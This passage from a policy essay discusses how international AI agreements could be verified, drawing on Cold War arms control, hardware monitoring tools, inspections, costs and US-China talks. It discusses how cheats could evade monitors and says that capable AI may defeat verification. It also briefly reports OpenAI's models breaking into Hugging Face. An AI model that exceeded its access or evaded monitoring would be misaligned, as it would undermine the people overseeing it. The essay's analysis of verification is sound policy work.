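This account of how talks could fail is convincing, but Cold War negotiators sometimes escaped the loop. The neutron detector distinguished one warhead from three without revealing how the warheads worked, and the host could watch the inspectors use it. Daley wants AI verification to have the same quality, which the essay calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The neutral data centres and network devices described earlier are attempts at this, but Daley considers them unproven against a determined state.

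Daley also recommends running joint tests before governments commit to positions. The tests would use agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, and would be independently replicated. The Group of Scientific Experts is the precedent, although Daley thinks two decades is too long to wait for results on AI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A five-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard today as it did in 1958, so seismologists could keep improving their methods against a fixed target. A compute threshold is a less stable target. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, as in the estimate cited earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in the ten years that seismology needed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every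 6 to 24 months.

Many nuclear methods also have no equivalent for software. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. One exception is a database of news, scientific papers and other public information, which the agency's software updates twice a day and its analysts review. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware would be much harder to introduce because it requires an authority that can demand the information.

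Staffing may also be harder for AI verification. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Fewer private employers competed for nuclear inspectors' skills.

The strategic situation with AI may also differ from that of the Cold War. Some Cold War agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first in AI would have much less reason to accept monitoring than one expecting its lead to be temporary.

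AI researchers can test their methods more easily than the seismologists could. The experts of 1958 had one underground explosion to study and could not order more. A team working on AI verification can run as many small training jobs as it can afford, hide forbidden work in some of them and count how often its method detects that work. These experiments would not show whether the method works on a frontier cluster run by a hostile state, but they should reveal bad ideas much sooner.

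Verification methods also depend on the number of parties. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, two-party agreements relied on the states' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors for 47 per cent of their checks, because hundreds of states cannot easily organise visits to one another. Frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement on large training runs could start between those two governments. Arms control achieved its strictest verification in two-party agreements. An international agreement on applications would have to cover companies in nearly every country. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its inspectors have an easier task because they know which chemicals to look for.

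## Whether verification research should start before there are rules to verify

Politics usually delayed arms control agreements longer than science did, but when the politics changed, negotiators sometimes needed instruments that nobody had finished. Supporters of early research on AI verification want to avoid repeating this. They argue that the tools take years to build and that rivals take even longer to trust them, while governments may suddenly want an agreement, perhaps after an accident. If the tools aren't ready, governments will have to choose between no agreement and a cruder one that can be checked without them, such as an agreement to shut down data centres. Supporters conclude that research, which is cheap by comparison, should start before anyone knows exactly which rules it will serve.

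### How long the tools would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from MIRI, estimates the lead time for several tools, from starting work on a tool to being able to rely on it.

| Tool | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Software that recognises types of work from power use and similar readings | Under 2 years |
| The sensors for that software | Months to years to mass-produce |
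| A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including the time they take to fill the installed stock |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |
| Protection of weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years |

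MIRI's researchers have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the estimates are lead times for a crash programme. They made them in November 2024, and two years later engineers are still testing prototypes on a few racks of servers.

In the RAND-led report on the six layers of verification, Baker and colleagues describe work that would clearly take a long time, though they give no overall estimate in years. For precise results, each AI chip might need its own sensor or network tap, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. With one sensor for every rack of 72 chips, the 20.2 million frontier chips mentioned earlier would need only about 280,000 sensors, but the measurements would have larger errors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation.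 Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which is roughly in line with MIRI's figures.

New chip features spread faster than one might expect, because the stock is growing so quickly. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, no old chips retire, and every new chip has the feature from now on. After t years the share of computing power with the feature is

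1 − 1/2^t

This share is half after one year and seven-eighths after three. But all 20.2 million old chips would still exist, and 10,000 of them can perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. A verifier who relied on new chips would therefore still need inspectors or added devices for the old ones until they wore out.

The hardware also changes during the research. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), a brochure from a maker of chip-design software, puts the time between generations of AI chips at 12 months, down from 18–24. A three-year project could therefore span three generations, and a device designed for one generation's connectors might be out of date by the time it is ready. But a security feature that misses one generation can be included in the next just a year later.

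Capabilities are harder to keep up with. If training methods keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years, which eight H100s could perform in about five months. A verification tool that arrived then might still help enforce rules on the largest training runs of its day, but it would be too late for a rule meant to stop today's capabilities from spreading. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit of this kind can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to oversee the frontier while society prepares defences.

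### Getting a rival to trust them

A rival will not yet rely on a prototype that has only worked in its makers' laboratory. Even certified security hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects cryptographic keys. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

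They recommend running pilots first, then having world-class experts attack the designs (red teaming), and only then manufacturing and adopting them. Each step must wait for the one before, so extra money shortens the whole process less than it shortens the design work. Except for the shared data centre, the lead times in the table mostly cover making a tool work and allow little time for persuading an adversary to trust it.

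That can be slow even when the science is good. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear test in 1988, 14 years after they signed the treaty limiting the size of such tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment but also warns that cooperation has risks. For a treaty with China, a fairly crude device that engineers from both countries designed together would probably be more useful than a better one that American firms developed in private.

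### How suddenly governments might want an agreement

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. The 1963 test-ban treaty came less than a year after the Cuban crisis, though it did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect. A shock can also make an agreement less likely, for instance if one government blames the other for it.

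Demand for AI verification grew noticeably over a few weeks in July 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They warn that AI research may soon become automated and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier. The 1,171 listed signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

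The signatories want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but they are not asking anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that they "don't want a pause". Their request is more striking because they work for companies that verification tools would monitor, although each company would also benefit from a limit that bound its competitors.

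Others want to act sooner. A letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish" a jointly negotiated framework for pacing their work, which third parties could independently verify. Based on the lead times above, inspectors and interviews are about the only methods that could be ready that soon.

### What governments could do without new tools

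A shutdown is easy to check, because a data centre that draws almost no power can't be training a large model. A rule that lets the same data centre run models for customers but not train new ones is much harder to check. A lack of verification tools therefore pushes governments towards blunt rules. Baker and colleagues already see this in the American ban on exporting advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless buyers as well as armies. If the American government could verify how buyers used the chips, it might be able to permit more sales.

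AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) disputes that these are the only choices. This guest commentary proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question staff and walk around the data centres. They could also examine the jobs using the most compute and find out whether AI systems were doing research on their own successors. Audits of chip suppliers would guard against hidden projects, and none of these measures requires new technology.

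The obvious difficulty is that inspectors would learn nearly everything. The commentary replies that the two countries would lose little, because the companies already leak secrets through staff who change jobs, published research, bribery and hacking. This is partly convincing for research ideas, which do spread quickly, but less so for data centres that also serve armies or intelligence agencies. The comparison with American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand is also weaker than it looks, because counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build them, whereas reading an AI company's code might teach an inspector how to build its models.

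Whole-lab inspection still seems a plausible way to start if both governments are frightened enough. MIRI's researchers agree that physical access can often replace missing technology. New tools would then help mainly by reducing how much each side has to reveal, so that governments could agree with less fear driving them. AI Frontiers itself suggests using the time gained from a slowdown to develop better verification.

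### Whether early research is cheap

Let C be the cost of the research, p the chance that governments come to want an agreement for which the tools matter, q the chance that starting now makes the difference, and B the benefit if it does. The research is worth its cost if

p × q × B > C

In MIRI's ratings, a tool of "medium" feasibility still needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. If each expert costs $500,000 a year with equipment, the work would cost at most $100 million. With p at 5 per cent and q at 20 per cent, the benefit would have to exceed $10 billion to justify spending that much.

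This is small compared with the cost of a general shutdown. At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, 20.2 million chips are worth about $500 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes more than $8 billion a month, not counting the lost work. Tools that prevented five or six weeks of unnecessary shutdown would therefore repay the research. But these values of p and q are only illustrations, and for someone who puts p at 0.1 per cent, the benefit would have to exceed $500 billion.

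The $100 million would pay for the innovation still needed for one tool, not for installing it everywhere. Finding a security flaw before chips leave the factory is much cheaper than replacing them later. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s because of such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

### Reasons to hold back

Some research done before the rules exist will be wasted. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that tool developers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. It is safer to start with work that many rules would need. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules on models, data and code pose the same basic problem of establishing what an AI developer actually used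 so that the verifier can test it. Repeatable calculations and a small, secure cluster for re-runs would help verify compliance with nearly all of these rules.

Researchers can also look for methods that depend less on particular hardware. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants discussed Mauricio Baker's proposal to test what is in a data centre's memory or prove that the operator has erased it. If an operator must fill a machine's memory with data chosen by the verifier and can quickly show that the data are there, little room is left for a hidden model. The hope is to do this without replacing or modifying the hardware.

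Political resistance is a more serious objection. Better verification methods do not make a government want an agreement, and the history of arms control includes long periods when usable methods existed but there was no treaty to verify. AI Frontiers describes sceptics who argue that a slowdown must wait for years of technical work, and a government that dislikes limits could use this as an excuse to fund research indefinitely instead of accepting them. Researchers can make that excuse harder to use by stating which simple checks would be good enough in the meantime.

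The tools may also be useful even if no treaty is ever signed. MIRI's researchers think many of the tools would work for domestic regulation, where the adversary is weaker. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries later. It argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less advanced models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

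The possibility of abuse is a reason to be selective about what to build. A government that can see what every large data centre computes could use that power against dissidents or business rivals, and whoever controls whether chips can run could switch off another country's industry. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to large-scale computing and to require several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. They decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, though these would make interviews more reliable. The first limit protects someone who runs a model at home, but not the millions of people whose conversations pass through large data centres. Checks that reveal only a pass or a fail would protect them more.

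Waiting could also make sense because AI may shorten the research. AI could make it much cheaper to prove mathematically that a chip or program does only what its design allows, which is called formal verification. Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI auditors might one day examine secret data and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors.

But AI would also help cheats. MIRI's researchers warn that it may be very difficult to build methods that withstand highly capable AI systems. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer employees will know enough to report a violation. The tools requested in the July statement are meant to pace automated AI research, so a government that waited for automated research to supply them might get them only after the acceleration it had wanted to control.

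AI will probably speed up manufacturing and diplomacy less than programming, so early funding should go first to long projects that AI cannot easily shorten. These include getting security features into chip designs, preparing to mass-produce sensors and running joint tests with Chinese engineers. MIRI's researchers also recommend that governments start tracking chips and their resale now, because years of missing sales records are hard to reconstruct. They also advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where inspectors are least likely to gain entry.

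### Who is doing the work

The field is small and young. Amodo traces it to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that the Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop on verifying AI treaties that about 40 people attended. Cankaya also writes that the work of building a research field is only beginning. The AViD meeting in May 2026 was more than twice as large, but it also covered ordinary commercial assurance.

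By their own accounts, two firms are working on hardware trials. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with DiFR, the method of re-running a model's answers described earlier. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded red team can try to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field most lacks this kind of evidence, though a rack in a friendly research cluster is very different from a hostile state's data centre.

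Published funding figures are low. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure devices that attach to AI chips. They expected a further $2–10 million after an announcement in 2025, not all of it for verification. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own security, some of which is useful for verification. For comparison, the United States budgeted $14.5 million for chemical weapons verification in 1990, when a dollar bought more than twice as much. Baker and colleagues also found that, as of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the specific technical problems they listed.

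By mid-2026 researchers had more ways into the field. FAR.AI's account of the AViD meeting lists quick research grants, an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving, and $10,000 payments from the Institute for Progress for winning proposals on AI verification and evaluation. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. These programmes help attract researchers, but securing and manufacturing devices for millions of chips would cost far more, which is presumably one reason the July signatories turned to the US government.

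### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to arrange talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the new dialogue one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. It notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but that Washington had not yet issued a parallel statement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the presidents issue a joint statement after a meeting in September. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees signs that the two countries are starting to agree on the importance of AI safety.

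Sharing safety tests would be an easier first step than inspecting each other's data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in July that both countries would benefit from sharing tests and safeguards, and added that China has useful experience because it already requires developers to register models and submit them for testing. Sharing tests would not show that either country was obeying a limit, but the engineers would learn each other's methods before they had to argue about violations.

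Researchers from both countries have started work on verification itself. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, has twelve American, Chinese and other authors. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods described earlier, audits and inspections seem to belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and network taps and secure chips to the third.

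Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The paper commits neither government to anything. Its main value may be that Chinese and American specialists now have a common list of options, which Western researchers could not have produced convincingly alone.

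### Early research for downstream applications

Nearly all of these programmes concern data centres. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small-scale computing and say this could be seen as an advantage because it limits government overreach. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, but research on hiring tools, medical software and private copies of models therefore gets little help from funders interested in treaties. The main exception is work on proving which model produced an answer, which companies have their own reason to fund because it would also reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model.

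For ordinary applications, the EU adopted rules on high-risk systems before the means of checking compliance were ready, and then postponed the rules. The missing technical standards don't depend on secure chips or trust between rivals, yet they are taking as long to develop as some of the hardware in MIRI's table.

Before there are rules for downstream applications, standards bodies could agree on how to measure the accuracy of a tool that ranks job applicants. Regulators could build registers that record which version of a model each product uses, and keep some test cases secret so that vendors cannot prepare for them. Companies that host models could attach a signed record of the model's version to each answer, which would help an inspector check whether a hiring tool had changed since its last audit. Most of this work would be useful under almost any future law, so there is less risk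 of preparing for the wrong rules.

Verification research is more urgent for weapons, because the experts who will draft rules in Geneva have only 2027 and 2028 to do it. In that time, a few governments could test the sealed attack recorders that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, with a neutral country trying to forge the records. Even a failed trial would give the drafters some evidence to work from.

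More research on verification is unlikely to achieve much for private copies of powerful models, because no instrument can count files that people have already copied to their own machines. Money for that problem would be better spent on making models harder to modify before release and on defences against the harm they could do.
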